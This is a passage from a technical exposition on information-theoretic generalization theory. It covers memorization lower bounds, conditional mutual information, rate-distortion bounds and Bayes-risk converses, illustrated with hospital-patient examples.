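The Littlestone dimension distinguishes the "exactly k" rules from thresholds. Suppose patients arrive one at a time, and a predictor must label each one before learning the right answer. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the best predictor makes on the worst sequence that some rule in the class fits perfectly. For the "exactly k" rules it is 1, because the predictor can say "healthy" until its first mistake, which reveals k. For thresholds it is about log₂ N, because an adversary can always choose the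 reading that splits the remaining thresholds in half, so it is infinite for thresholds on an infinite line.

Pradeep and colleagues prove that a class of finite Littlestone dimension d has an information complexity of at most

2^d + log₂(d + 1) + 4.6 bits.

Conversely, a class of infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long sequences of thresholds, so its information complexity is infinite by Livni and Moran's theorem. Learning with bounded information is therefore possible exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite.

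The proof starts from a learner that outputs one particular rule with a small but guaranteed probability η. A second learner runs the first on many separate batches of data and outputs the rule that appears most often. Only rules with a probability above η/4 are likely to appear most often, and there are fewer than 4/η of those, so the output reveals little more than log₂(4/η) bits. This takes a number of examples that is doubly exponential in d, and the bound on information can be very loose. For 64-bit thresholds, the bound is about 2^64 bits, compared with 7 for the random learner. For rules that pick out a flat subspace of dimension d, Pradeep and colleagues find a learner that needs only about log₂ d bits.

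### Conditions seen only once

For thresholds, every accurate learner has some distribution on which its classifier carries a lot of information about the training data, but another learner's classifier may carry little on that same distribution. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues found problems where accurate classifiers must carry a lot of information on average over a prior that the learner knows.

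Suppose there are 10,000 equally common conditions and the hospital has 10,000 records. About 37% of the conditions appear exactly once, so a new patient has about a 37% chance of having one of them. A learner that fails on these conditions loses much of the accuracy it could have had.

In one of their tasks, each record lists d yes-or-no features and the patient's condition, and the learner must predict a new patient's condition from the features alone. Each condition fixes the values of a small random set of features, and every other feature is a coin flip. If d is 10,000 and each condition fixes about 600 features, the learner cannot tell from a single record which ones are fixed.

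The classifier can still recognize the condition by comparing a new patient's whole record with the stored ones. A new patient with the same condition matches the stored record on about 5,300 features. A patient with another condition matches it on about 5,000, give or take 50. Even the best match among 3,700 unrelated records will usually be below 5,200.

Suppose the learner keeps only a quarter of the features. The right record then matches on about 1,325 of 2,500, and an unrelated one on about 1,250, with a standard deviation of 25. The gap is three standard deviations, so among 3,700 unrelated records about five will match at least as well by chance. The learner must therefore store most of the record, although 94% of what it stores is unrelated to the condition.

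Brown and colleagues prove a general version of this, with the number of fixed features close to the smallest that makes recognition possible. For any learner whose error is within a small constant of the lowest possible,

I(S;W|θ) ≥ constant × nd bits.

The whole data set has only nd bits, and the bound counts only information about sampling noise. Someone who knew which features each condition fixes could describe an accurate classifier in far fewer bits. The proof depends on the learner having to choose among many conditions. A learner that had to recognize only one of the k conditions could do so reliably with about d/log k bits.

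Their other main task resembles text prediction. Each source has its own random string of d bits, an example is an initial piece of the string, and the learner must predict the bit that follows a new initial piece. With one example from a source, a learner whose error is within ε of the best possible must reveal at least

((d + 1)/2) × (1 − h(2ε)) bits,

with h measured in bits. The first factor is the average length of an example, so a learner within one percentage point of the best must keep 86% of it. The learner doesn't know which bit it will have to predict, so it can't discard any part of the string. If the strings contain random errors, it can't tell them from correct bits and has to store them too.

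Brown and colleagues also restate this task as a set of threshold problems with d-bit readings. In this version, near-optimal learners must reveal almost all nd bits, but the learner that picks a random consistent threshold reveals at most about log₂ d + 1 bits per threshold. That learner must therefore be far from optimal. It fits the data perfectly, but with one or two examples per threshold, a perfect fit does not guarantee accuracy.

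In a further variation, accurate learners have to store useless records. Half of all patients have one of a moderate number of fairly common conditions, and the other half have one of an enormous number of conditions so rare that none is likely to appear twice. When a condition has appeared only once, the learner cannot tell which kind it is, so it has to store the record.

These theorems bound the information in a classifier, but that information may be hard to extract. Brown and colleagues therefore also trained logistic regression and neural networks on synthetic records like those above, then attacked the trained classifiers using only queries. For example, they searched for the input to which the classifier gave the highest probability of a certain condition. On average, they recovered more than 97% of the bits of the records that were the only ones of their kind, which are the records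 a hospital has most reason to protect.

The proofs assume that the conditions are independent of each other, which is unrealistic for images or language. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions to hold without this assumption, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details that the learner cannot separate. Their bound also depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 records for the same 10,000 conditions, only four or five conditions would appear exactly once, and the bound would require the classifier to carry almost no information.

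### From a new patient to a bound on memorization

Feldman and colleagues extend the analysis to conditions with several examples. They reduce the problem to deciding whether a new patient has a particular rare condition. Suppose the hospital takes d = 1,000,000 measurements of each patient, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The condition shifts each measurement by its own small random amount, typically 0.07 standard deviations. The learner sees n patients with the condition. It doesn't need records of patients without the condition, since it already knows their distribution.

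In the notation of the paper, θ is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and a patient with the condition has measurements λθ plus normal noise of variance 1 − λ². Here λ² = 0.005. The argument uses a stronger form of the data-processing inequality. Suppose that A and B are related and that someone produces W from B alone. The ordinary inequality gives I(W;A) ≤ I(W;B). If A and B are only weakly related, a strong data-processing inequality gives

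I(W;A) ≤ ρ × I(W;B), with ρ below 1.

If A and B are normal variables with correlation r in each coordinate, then ρ = r², so any W that carries one nat of information about A must carry at least 1/r² nats about B.

The first step is to show that an accurate classifier carries information about a patient it has never seen. Let X be a new patient with the condition. The classifier usually says "yes" to X, but usually says "no" to a patient without the condition. Averaged over all possible θ, both kinds of patient have the same distribution, so the classifier can tell them apart only because it is related to X. For a classifier with error α, this requires

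I(W;X) ≥ (1 − 2α) ln((1 − α)/α),

which is 1.76 nats at an error of 10% and 4.5 nats at 1%.

The next step uses the weak relation between X and the training data. Everything the training data contain about θ is in their average, and each coordinate of that average has only a slight correlation with the same coordinate of X. The strong inequality holds with

ρ = λ⁴n/(1 + λ²(n − 1)).

With one training example, ρ is λ⁴ = 0.000025. The classifier must then carry 40,000 nats about the training data for every nat about the new patient.

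Some of this information is about θ, which a learner has good reason to keep. To remove it, Feldman and colleagues apply the strong inequality again, this time to θ and the training data. It shows that at most a fraction τ of I(S;W) is about θ, where τ = λ²n/(1 + λ²(n − 1)). The rest is sampling-noise information:

I(S;W|θ) ≥ ((1 − τ)/ρ) × I(W;X) = ((1 − λ²)/(λ⁴n)) × I(W;X).

For a single example to be enough for accurate classification, λ⁴ has to be a constant divided by d. The lower bound is then of order d/n. In the hospital's case, it gives these values:

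| Error of the classifier | 1 example | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3,200 nats | 320 | 32 |
| 25% | 22,000 | 2,200 | 220 |
| 10% | 70,000 | 7,000 | 700 |
| 1% | 180,000 | 18,000 | 1,800 |

A simple learner comes close to this bound. It averages the training examples, keeps the first k coordinates of the average, rounds them, and predicts "yes" when a new patient's measurements are sufficiently aligned with them. For an error of about 0.6%, k must be the full 1,000,000 with one example, about 105,000 with ten, and about 15,000 with a hundred. Feldman and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind matches the d/n bound up to a logarithmic factor for n up to a small multiple of √d. For larger n the lower bound still holds, but they don't know of a learner that matches it.

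### Why more data lowers the bound

With one example, each stored measurement is mostly noise and carries very little information about the next patient, so the learner needs very many measurements. Averaging over n examples reduces the noise, so each coordinate of the average is better evidence and the learner can reach the same accuracy with fewer coordinates. In the formula, ρ grows almost in proportion to n at first, so each nat about a new patient requires fewer nats about the training data.

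How quickly the bound falls depends on the kind of noise. Feldman and colleagues compare three problems, all of which need on the order of d bits with one example.

| Problem | Memorization needed with n examples | Range of n |
|---|---|---|
| Normal measurements with small shifts | about d/n | matching learner for n up to order √d |
| Yes-or-no features, each slightly biased | about d/n | n up to order √d |
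| Yes-or-no features, a few fixed and the rest random | about d/2^(2n) | n up to order log d |

For slightly biased features, the need for memorization almost disappears once n passes about √d log d, because a majority vote on each feature then recovers the direction of every bias with near certainty. The output is almost entirely determined by θ and contains almost no other information about the sample. With normally distributed measurements, however, the shifts can take any real value, so no finite sample identifies them exactly.

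The last row shows Brown and colleagues' record-matching problem for a single condition, where each new example cuts the requirement to about a quarter. A feature that varies between two patients with the condition cannot be fixed, so the learner can drop it. Each new example eliminates about half of the remaining random features. This doubles the share of fixed features among those left, and when each feature is twice as informative, a quarter as many are enough.

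Feldman and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, the information a classifier must carry about a data set with many conditions is at least of the order of a weighted sum of the separate bounds. The weight of each bound depends on how many examples the condition has and how well the learner recognizes it. In the earlier example of 100,000 records for 10,000 conditions, each condition has about ten examples and, if the measurements are normal, contributes about d/10. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the classifier must still memorize the equivalent of 1,000 complete records, even though almost no condition appears only once.

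Feldman and colleagues argue that language modeling involves many problems of this kind. Language models predict the next piece of text and represent similar contexts by nearby points, and many clusters of similar contexts have few examples. They cite an estimate by Nasr and colleagues that at least 0.85% of the training data could be extracted from the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The estimate shows that memorization happens, but not how much of it was necessary, which depends on whether the clusters in real text resemble the ones in the theorems.

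### The shape of the risk–information curve

The curve in the last section gives the least information needed to achieve a given population risk. When many features each carry a little evidence, this curve is very high except near the risk of a blind guess. With one example of the rare condition, a learner limited to 50 nats of sampling-noise information has an error of at least 48.7%, while a learner without a limit can get below 1%. With 100 examples, the error under the same limit is still at least 37%. More data lowers the whole curve, so a limit that greatly increases the error for a small sample may not increase it for a large one.

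The mutual information bound on the gap is of little use in the same region. At 1% error, the table gives a minimum of about 180,000/n nats, so the square-root bound on the gap is at least 300/n. With fewer than 300 examples, this exceeds 1 and is uninformative. But the learner that stores the average recognizes every training patient and misses less than 1% of new ones, so its true gap is less than 1%. The bound is informative only if I(S;W|θ) is well below n. When accuracy requires about d/n nats, this takes more than about √d examples. Some conditional measures of information never exceed a fixed amount per example, and the next section considers whether they give better bounds.

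A limit on average risk also affects which patients a low-information learner serves well. If a condition affects a fraction p of patients, a data set of n records has about pn examples of it, and recognizing it takes about d/(pn) nats. Recognizing it lowers the overall risk by at most p, so the information needed per unit of risk reduction is at least of order d/(p²n), which is four times as high for a condition that is half as common. A learner that minimizes information under such a limit would therefore stop recognizing the rarest conditions first.

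## The case for counting information after compression or conditioning

Suppose the hospital's model has a single weight between 0 and 1, and a learner chooses 0.412 after seeing 10,000 records. Before outputting the weight, it appends all the records, coded as digits, after the third decimal place. This changes the weight by less than 0.001, so the predictions, the training error and the population risk barely change. But anyone who has the weight can now recover the whole data set. If each record consists of 1,000 random bits, I(S;W) rises from at most 6.9 nats to 6.9 million. For a loss between 0 and 1, the mutual information bound on the gap rises from 0.019 to 18.6, although the gap itself has barely changed and cannot exceed 1.

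Mutual information stays the same under any one-to-one recoding of the hypothesis, so it cannot distinguish a digit that decides predictions from one that has no effect on them. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020) describes a learner for thresholds that illustrates this. Many thresholds fit the same data perfectly, and the learner picks one whose last binary digits encode the data.

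Ordinary learners can do as badly by this measure as that contrived one. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, note that I(S;W) can be infinite when the data and the hypothesis are continuous and the learner is deterministic. The sample mean in the normal example was one such case. Steinke and Zakynthinou trace the problem to single data points. One continuous measurement has infinitely many digits, so a learner that reveals one record out of 10,000 and nothing else has infinite I(S;W), even though one record can hardly cause overfitting.

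This objection is stronger against using I(S;W) to measure a given learner than against minimizing it. Rounding the weight to three decimals removes the stored records with almost no increase in risk, so a learner that minimizes information under a risk limit would never keep them. But minimization cannot help when every accurate learner has a large I(S;W), as with very finely measured thresholds. The stored digits also reveal patients' records, so the remedies in this section are meant for predicting the generalization gap, not for protecting the data.

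### A compressed stand-in

One remedy is to round the hypothesis before counting. Sefidgaran, Gohari and colleagues (2022), in *Rate-Distortion Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Learning Algorithms*, bound the gap of W through a compressed stand-in Ŵ, a coarser hypothesis with nearly the same gap. If the loss is σ-subgaussian, then for every ε ≥ 0,

|gap of W| ≤ √(2σ² R_gap(ε)/n) + ε,

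where

R_gap(ε) = the minimum of I(S;Ŵ) over all stand-ins whose average gap is within ε of the average gap of W.

The proof applies Xu and Raginsky's theorem to the stand-in Ŵ and then adds ε. Ŵ appears only in the proof, and the hospital still uses W.

This is a second rate–distortion problem. The reproduction is now the stand-in, and the distortion is the change in the gap,

gap of w on s − gap of ŵ on s.

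Sefidgaran and colleagues also interpret the rate in terms of coding. An algorithm learns m hypotheses, one from each of m independent training sets, and a codebook fixed in advance contains e^(mR) lists of m hypotheses each. If, for large m, the codebook almost always contains a list whose average gap is within ε of the learned hypotheses' average gap, then the bound holds with R in place of R_gap(ε).

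For the decimal-digits learner, a stand-in that keeps only the first k decimals of the weight has 10^k possible values, so it carries at most k ln 10 nats. If the loss changes by at most 1 per unit change in the weight, dropping the other digits changes the training error and the population risk by less than 10^(−k) each, so ε can be 2 × 10^(−k).

| Decimals kept | Information, at most | ε | Bound on the gap |
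|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 nats | 0.2 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.02 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 0.0002 | 0.022 |
| all | 6.9 million | 0 | 18.6 |

Three decimals give the best bound, close to the 0.019 for the learner that never stored the records.

Without the assumption about the loss, or some similar link between the weight and the loss, the theorem is nearly trivial. A stand-in that always outputs the same hypothesis has no information and no gap, so we could set ε equal to the size of the true gap, and the bound would reduce to the gap being at most itself. The theorem is useful when we can limit how much the stand-in changes the gap without knowing the gap.

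Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore give a version for losses that change by at most L per unit of distance between hypotheses. It replaces R_gap(ε) with the rate–distortion function of W itself at an average distance of ε/(2L). This function depends only on the learner's overall output distribution. They illustrate the result with the sample mean, but they assume that the loss changes by at most a constant times the *squared* distance. This is too strong, because it forces the loss to be the same for every hypothesis. If we divide the path between two hypotheses into k equal steps, the assumption limits the total change to 1/k of the original limit, and k can be as large as we like.

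Ordinary distance gives a sound example. Let W be the mean of 100 normal draws with variance 1, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1 with L = 1. I(S;W) is infinite, but a stand-in that is on average 0.012 away from W needs only 1.9 nats, and the bound on the gap is 0.12. Measuring the information about each example separately, as *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) describes, also gives a finite bound here. The mean carries only 0.005 nats about any one draw, which limits the gap to 0.05. This method doesn't help with the decimal-digits learner, whose weight reveals every record in full.

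For a hypothesis with many weights, the cost of precision depends on how its possible values are spread out. If they fill a d-dimensional region, each extra decimal costs about d ln 10 nats, but if they all lie along one smooth curve, it costs about ln 10 nats, however many weights there are. The rate–distortion dimension measures this cost as the growth of the rate relative to ln(1/ε). When the convergence is uniform and n is large enough, Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that

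|gap| ≤ √(4σ² × dimension × ln(nL²)/n).

With dimension 1, L = 1 and a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is 3 percentage points at n = 10,000. With a million independent weights, it would be far above 1, so compression has to remove most of the model's information before such a bound is useful.

Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove a bound for a single training set that depends on the allowed probability of failure δ only through ln(1/δ) and an information term. The bound requires the hypothesis to be compressible under every joint distribution of S and W whose KL divergence from the true one is at most ln(1/δ). Conditioning on an event of probability δ produces such a distribution, so a learner that leaks a lot of information on 1% of samples gets a poor bound at 99% confidence, even if it leaks little on average.

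The hospital generally cannot compute these bounds, because they depend on the unknown joint distribution of S and W. *Data-dependent Generalization Bounds via Variable-Size Compressibility* (Sefidgaran and Zaidi, 2023) addresses this by letting the rate vary with the training set and the hypothesis. Its bounds include several PAC-Bayesian bounds as special cases.

### Conditioning on a paired sample

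Steinke and Zakynthinou change the question instead of the hypothesis. They imagine 2n independent records from μ, arranged in n pairs. A fair coin decides which record of each pair goes into the training set. The learner never sees the other records, which exist only in the analysis. If U denotes the n coin flips, the conditional mutual information of the learner is

CMI = I(W;U | the 2n records).

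I(S;W) measures how well an observer could reconstruct the training data from the hypothesis alone. CMI measures how well an observer who already has all the pairs could work out which record of each pair the learner used. The n coin flips that choose these records have an entropy of n bits, so CMI is at most n bits, or n ln 2 nats. A learner that reveals one record and nothing else has a CMI of 1 bit, however many digits the record contains.

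We can see exactly what CMI leaves out. The pairs and the coin flips together determine S, and W depends on them only through S, so I(S;W) equals the information that W carries about the pairs and flips together. By the chain rule,

I(S;W) = I(W; the 2n records) + CMI.

CMI is therefore never larger than I(S;W). For the decimal-digits learner, I(S;W) is 10 million bits, of which 9,990,000 describe the records in the pairs and 10,000 describe the coin flips.

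For a loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

|gap| ≤ √(2 CMI/n).

The proof follows that of Xu and Raginsky's theorem. The gap is the average difference in loss between the unused and used records of a pair. If W came from a separate set of coin flips, each difference would be equally likely to have either sign. Since it lies between −1 and 1, it is 1-subgaussian, and the average over n pairs contributes at most λ²/(2n) to the logarithm in Donsker and Varadhan's formula. Choosing the best λ gives the bound. The subgaussian constant is 1 here instead of 1/2, so the CMI bound is tighter than Xu and Raginsky's only when CMI is less than a quarter of I(S;W).

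For learners that fit their training data perfectly, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove a stronger result for 0–1 loss:

population risk ≤ (CMI in bits)/n.

Threshold learners show how much conditioning can reduce the measured information. One such learner puts its threshold at the lowest reading of any ill patient in the training set. Given the pairs, the lowest ill reading among all 2n records is in the training set with probability 1/2. If it isn't, the next lowest is there with probability at least 1/2, and so on. The output is therefore about as uncertain as the number of coin flips needed to get the first head, which has an entropy of 2 bits. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the learner's CMI is at most 2 bits for any n, however precise the measurements are. With 10,000 patients, its population risk is at most 0.02%.

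*Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2021) extends this to any learner whose output depends on at most k of its examples and would stay the same if any of the others were missing. Such a learner has a CMI of at most 2k bits. With the other coin flips fixed, a flip can affect the output only if, when the learner trains on both records of that pair, one of them is among the k examples its output depends on. This has a probability of at most about 2k/n, so each of the n flips contributes at most about 2k/n bits.

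A support vector machine is a learner of this kind. It separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples. With d measurements per patient, at most d + 1 examples determine the boundary. With 20 measurements and 10,000 patients, the CMI is at most 42 bits. If some flat boundary makes no errors, the population risk is at most 0.42%.

CMI is still an average over training sets, so it doesn't rule out rare failures. Steinke and Zakynthinou point out that a learner that memorizes all its data with probability p, and otherwise ignores it, has a CMI of about pn bits.

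Lu and colleagues let the number of spare records, m, vary instead of fixing one for each training record, and pick the n training examples at random from a pool of n + m. With m = 1, there are only n + 1 possible training sets instead of 2^n, so the information is easier to compute, but the bound is looser in their example. As m goes to infinity, their framework recovers bounds based on ordinary mutual information. Someone who knows an unlimited pool of records knows the distribution μ, which I(S;W) takes as given.

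### Information in the losses

Conditioning alone doesn't help with the decimal-digits learner. Anyone who holds the pairs and reads the stored records knows the result of every coin flip, so the CMI is the full n bits. The bound on the gap is then √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is smaller than 18.6 but still too large to be useful.

Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore define a further measure, evaluated CMI, which replaces the hypothesis with its losses on the 2n records:

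evaluated CMI = I(losses on the 2n records; U | the 2n records).

Evaluated CMI is at most CMI, by the data-processing inequality. It still bounds the generalization gap, because the proof depends on the hypothesis only through its losses.

Even when the learner hides its data in the last digits of a threshold, the 0–1 losses carry at most ln 20,001 = 9.9 nats, because a threshold can label 20,000 distinct readings in only 20,001 ways. For a learner with no training errors, population risk is at most 1.5 times the evaluated CMI in nats, divided by n, so this learner's risk is at most 0.15%. Haghifam and colleagues prove more generally that the evaluated CMI of any learner whose outputs come from a class of VC dimension d is at most d ln(6n) nats.

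If the single-weight model from the start of the section uses squared-error loss, someone who knows the records and their exact losses can solve for the weight, including the stored digits, so the evaluated CMI is again n bits. Evaluated CMI removes irrelevant digits only when the loss is coarse, such as a count of right and wrong labels, so with smooth losses we still have to round the weights.

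Evaluated CMI does better with the last section's classifier for a rare condition, which stored the average of its training patients, recognized all of them and missed less than 1% of new ones. When the training set is small compared with the number of measurements, the stored average identifies the patients that went into it, so CMI is close to its maximum. Evaluated CMI is much smaller. Haghifam and colleagues prove that for any learner with zero training error and population risk r,

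(2/3) r ≤ (evaluated CMI)/n ≤ h(r) + r ln 2.

At r = 1%, evaluated CMI is at most 0.063 nats per example. This implies a risk of at most 9.4%, whereas the bound based on CMI is uninformative.

This calculation started from the risk it was meant to bound, which points to a weakness of evaluated CMI as an explanation. For a learner with zero training error, the inequality ties evaluated CMI to the risk, up to a logarithmic factor, so reporting a small value is close to restating that the learner predicts well. Lu and colleagues list a series of increasingly tight measures, which count the information in the predictions on the 2n records, then in the losses, then in the difference between the losses in each pair. The last measure in the series, based on a binarized loss, characterizes the gap exactly.

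CMI applies to every loss function at once, and no later processing of the hypothesis can increase it. Measures based on losses bound the generalization gap only for the loss used to compute them, but they are tighter because they discard everything about the hypothesis that does not affect that loss.

### Recovering the classical rates

We can test these measures against what VC theory already proves. I(S;W) does not reproduce those results for thresholds, but CMI nearly does. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that for every class of VC dimension d, some learner that minimizes the training error has a CMI of at most d ln n + 2 nats.

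The learner puts all the rules in the class in a fixed order and picks the first one with the fewest training errors. On a computer, the order can be alphabetical by the rules' binary codes. If the learner outputs rule w, no earlier rule gives all 2n records the same labels as w, because that rule would make equally few training errors and the learner would have picked it instead. The labels that w gives the 2n records therefore determine w. A class of VC dimension d can label 2n records in at most e²n^d ways, so the learner has at most that many possible outputs for those records.

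The fixed order matters because a learner that can choose freely among equally good rules can encode data in that choice, as the threshold learner did. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the CMI is at most 94 nats, so if the learner fits its data perfectly, its population risk is at most 1.4%.

When some rule in the class makes no errors, the best learners have an expected risk of order d/n. The CMI bound exceeds this by a factor of order ln n, so Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that some learner has a CMI of order d. They expected to find a proper one, which always outputs a rule from the class. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *On the Information Complexity of Proper Learners for VC Classes*, proved that proper learners cannot achieve this in general.

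Their argument is by contradiction. If CMI and n times the training error both stayed below a constant, the expected risk would be at most another constant C divided by n. By Markov's inequality, C/(εδ) examples would then suffice to keep the risk below ε with probability 1 − δ. But for some classes of finite VC dimension, every proper learner needs at least on the order of (1/ε) ln(1/ε) examples. For fixed δ, this exceeds C/(εδ) once ε is small enough. The logarithm therefore reflects a limitation of proper learners, and Haghifam and colleagues note that no proper learner can avoid it for evaluated CMI either.

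### A vote among five learners

Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, removed the logarithm for evaluated CMI with an improper learner. They assume that some rule in the class makes no errors. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Shuffle the n examples and split them into five equal parts.
2. In each part, replace some examples with copies of others, so that the part looks like n/5 independent draws from the whole training set.
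3. Train a base learner on each part, using one whose expected risk is of the optimal order.
4. Label each new patient by a majority vote of the five resulting classifiers.

The second step is needed because the base learner's guarantee assumes independent draws. Such draws would contain some repeats, but part of a shuffled data set contains none. The algorithm therefore generates a random pattern of repeats and copies examples to match it.

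Voting removes the logarithm that a single learner's rare errors introduce. The final classifier is either right or wrong on each of the 2n records, and evaluated CMI is at most the sum of the entropies of these 2n outcomes, given the algorithm's own random choices. Suppose that d = 10 and n = 10,000, and that a single learner mislabels each of the 20,000 records with probability p = 0.001 over the coin flips. The expected number of errors is 20, which is of order d. But the entropies add up to 158 nats, because an outcome with a small probability p has an entropy of about p ln(1/p), which includes the logarithmic factor ln(1/p).

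If a wrong vote requires two independent learners to be wrong, its probability is p², or one in a million, and the entropies add up to 0.3 nats. If the 20 expected errors were instead concentrated on 40 records, each with p = 1/2, voting would help much less, but ln(1/p) would also be small, and the total would be 22 nats. In general, p² ln(1/p²) is at most a constant times p, so the sum stays of order d however the errors are spread. The five classifiers are independent in the required sense because they learn from separate parts of the data, and separate coin flips decide what is in each part.

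Hanneke and Wang need five learners because they want a guarantee for every set of 2n records, including one an adversary has paired up. A base learner may then do badly on records from its own part. If one learner is always wrong on a record, a vote of three is wrong when either of the others errs, which has probability of order p, while a vote of five is wrong only when at least two of the other four err, which has probability of order p². If the 2n records are random draws from μ, each base learner has a guarantee on all of them, and a vote of three is enough, provided its base learner also has a small training error.

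The vote is improper because a majority vote over rules from a class may not belong to the class. For example, if the class consists of the rules "ill only if the reading is exactly k" and the five classifiers have five different values of k, no reading gets more than one vote for "ill". The majority then labels everyone healthy, which no rule in the class does.

The algorithm's average training error is also of order d/n, so the bound recovers the optimal order of the expected risk. But its constants are too large for practical use. Hanneke and Wang prove that evaluated CMI is at most 1,920n times the base learner's expected risk when trained on n/5 examples. Even if that risk were only d/n, the older bound of d ln n + 2 nats would be smaller unless n had more than 500 digits.

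Hanneke and Wang leave open whether any learner has a CMI of order d for every class. Their proof counts only right and wrong labels on the 2n records, while CMI also includes information from the classifier's predictions on all other inputs. For the learner with a fixed order of rules, those predictions add nothing, since the labels on the 2n records determine the whole rule. For the vote, two classifiers can agree on all 2n records and differ elsewhere, and those differences may reveal more about the coin flips, so a bound on CMI would have to limit that information too. Even with such a bound, CMI may be large for accurate learners in problems outside VC theory, such as the convex problems in a later section.

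## The case for treating the data as a code for the truth

So far we have treated the training set as the message and the hypothesis as a compressed version of it. But the hospital collects records to learn about patients in general, and the records are an imperfect description of the distribution they came from. We can therefore start the compression problem one step earlier, with the true distribution as the source, the training set as its codeword, the learner as the decoder, and the excess risk of the hypothesis as the distortion. The difficulty is then that the learner has too little information.

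### What the data can supply

As before, let θ index the possible distributions and give it a prior. The rate–distortion function of the truth is

R(D) = the minimum of I(θ;W) over all channels P(w|θ) with average excess risk at most D.

The channel in this definition may look at θ directly, while a real learner sees only n examples. Still, sampling followed by learning is one channel from θ to W, so a learner with average excess risk D must have I(θ;W) ≥ R(D). Because it makes W from S alone, the data-processing inequality gives I(θ;W) ≤ I(θ;S). Hence an average excess risk of D is possible only if

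R(D) ≤ I(θ;S).

The left side is the amount of information the task requires, and the right side is the amount the data provide. Information theorists call an impossibility result like this a converse. Nokleby and Beirami (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models*, estimate both sides and then find the smallest D for which the inequality holds. This D is a lower bound on the risk of every learning algorithm.

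Take the normal mean again, with a prior variance of 1 and n = 100 draws of variance 1. As we saw, R(D) = ½ ln(1/D) for this problem. The sample mean contains everything the data reveal about θ and has noise of variance 1/n, so I(θ;S) = ½ ln(1 + n). The converse requires

½ ln(1/D) ≤ ½ ln(1 + n), or D ≥ 1/(n + 1) = 1/101.

The posterior mean has exactly this excess risk, so the bound cannot be improved in this case. The bound also implies that an excess risk of 0.001 requires at least 999 draws.

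The bound is also exact for the hospital with one record and two rules, when it knows that 70% of patients belong to one group but not which. One record supplies ln 2 − h(0.3) = 0.08 nats about which group is larger. The wrong rule has an excess risk of 0.4, so R(D) = ln 2 − h(D/0.4), and D must be at least 0.12. The population risk is therefore at least 0.42, the minimum we found earlier.

Three records supply 0.21 nats, which gives D ≥ 0.075, but the best learner, a majority vote, has an excess risk of 0.086. The learner misses the bound because the records are stronger evidence when they all agree than when they don't, whereas the best code with the same information would leave the decoder equally sure every time.

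### Nature's code and the best code

An engineer can design an encoder, but the hospital has to accept independent sampling. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues therefore compare three versions of the problem, each of which minimizes the average excess risk under a limit of R nats:

- In the first, the hypothesis may depend on θ directly, and I(θ;W) is at most R. This is ordinary rate–distortion theory and gives a lower bound on the other two.
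- In the second, the learner sees only the data, and I(θ;W) is at most R.
- In the third, the learner sees only the data, and I(S;W) is at most R. This is the minimum-information problem from the section on population risk, and it gives an upper bound on the second.

For the normal mean with n = 100, all three have simple formulas.

| Limit R, nats | Sees θ, limit on I(θ;W) | Sees data, limit on I(θ;W) | Sees data, limit on I(S;W) |
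|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| 2.31 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0197 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0099 | 0.0124 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The first two columns agree until R reaches 2.31 nats, which is all the information the data contain about θ. Beyond that, a learner that sees only the data cannot improve. The last column is higher because its limit also includes information about sampling noise. As n grows with R fixed, all three values converge in this example, and Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove the same for a broad class of problems in which the data eventually determine the truth.

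The first version also limits how fast excess risk can fall. If θ consists of p real numbers and the distribution varies smoothly with them, I(θ;S) grows like (p/2) ln n. For squared error, R(D) grows like (p/2) ln(1/D) as D shrinks. Equating the two shows that excess risk is at least of order p/n, under further technical conditions that linear regression satisfies. For bounded squared loss, earlier work by Xu and Raginsky gives an upper bound of the same order.

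The data may also supply information that has no bearing on the loss. In one of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues' examples, each observation has two coordinates, and the loss depends only on the first, which one observation is enough to determine. Later observations still add information about the second coordinate, although the excess risk is already zero. The side of the inequality that gives the information needed must therefore be derived from the loss.

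### Lower bounds for classifiers

Classification is harder to treat this way, because the reproduction is a whole function. In *Rate-Distortion Bounds on Bayes Risk in Supervised Learning*, Nokleby, Beirami and Calderbank (2016) consider a learner that estimates the probability of each label for every possible patient. They take the distance between the estimated and true probabilities as the distortion, and bound R(D) using the interpolation dimension, the number of patients whose true probabilities are enough to determine the whole function. If the probability of illness follows a logistic curve in one blood marker, with unknown position and steepness, two patients are enough.

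In most of the case studies the lower bound on this distance falls as 1/√n, and in one problem without label noise it falls as 1/n. The bounds have the right order in every case. The distance is an upper bound on the excess classification error, so it can be large while the error is small, and a lower bound on it does not directly limit the number of wrong labels. For example, a classifier that gives every ill patient a 60% probability of illness when the true figure is 95% still labels them all correctly.

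Nokleby and Beirami bound the classification error itself when the true rule makes no mistakes. They need a condition on the parameters: on average, moving them by some amount must change the labels of at least a proportional share of patients. Under this condition, with μ as the constant of proportionality and d parameters,

R(D) ≥ h(θ) − d ln(2eD/μ),

where h(θ) is the differential entropy of the prior, the analogue of entropy for continuous variables. The condition fails for a flat boundary described by a vector of weights, because doubling every weight changes no labels. Such a model first needs a description without the redundancy.

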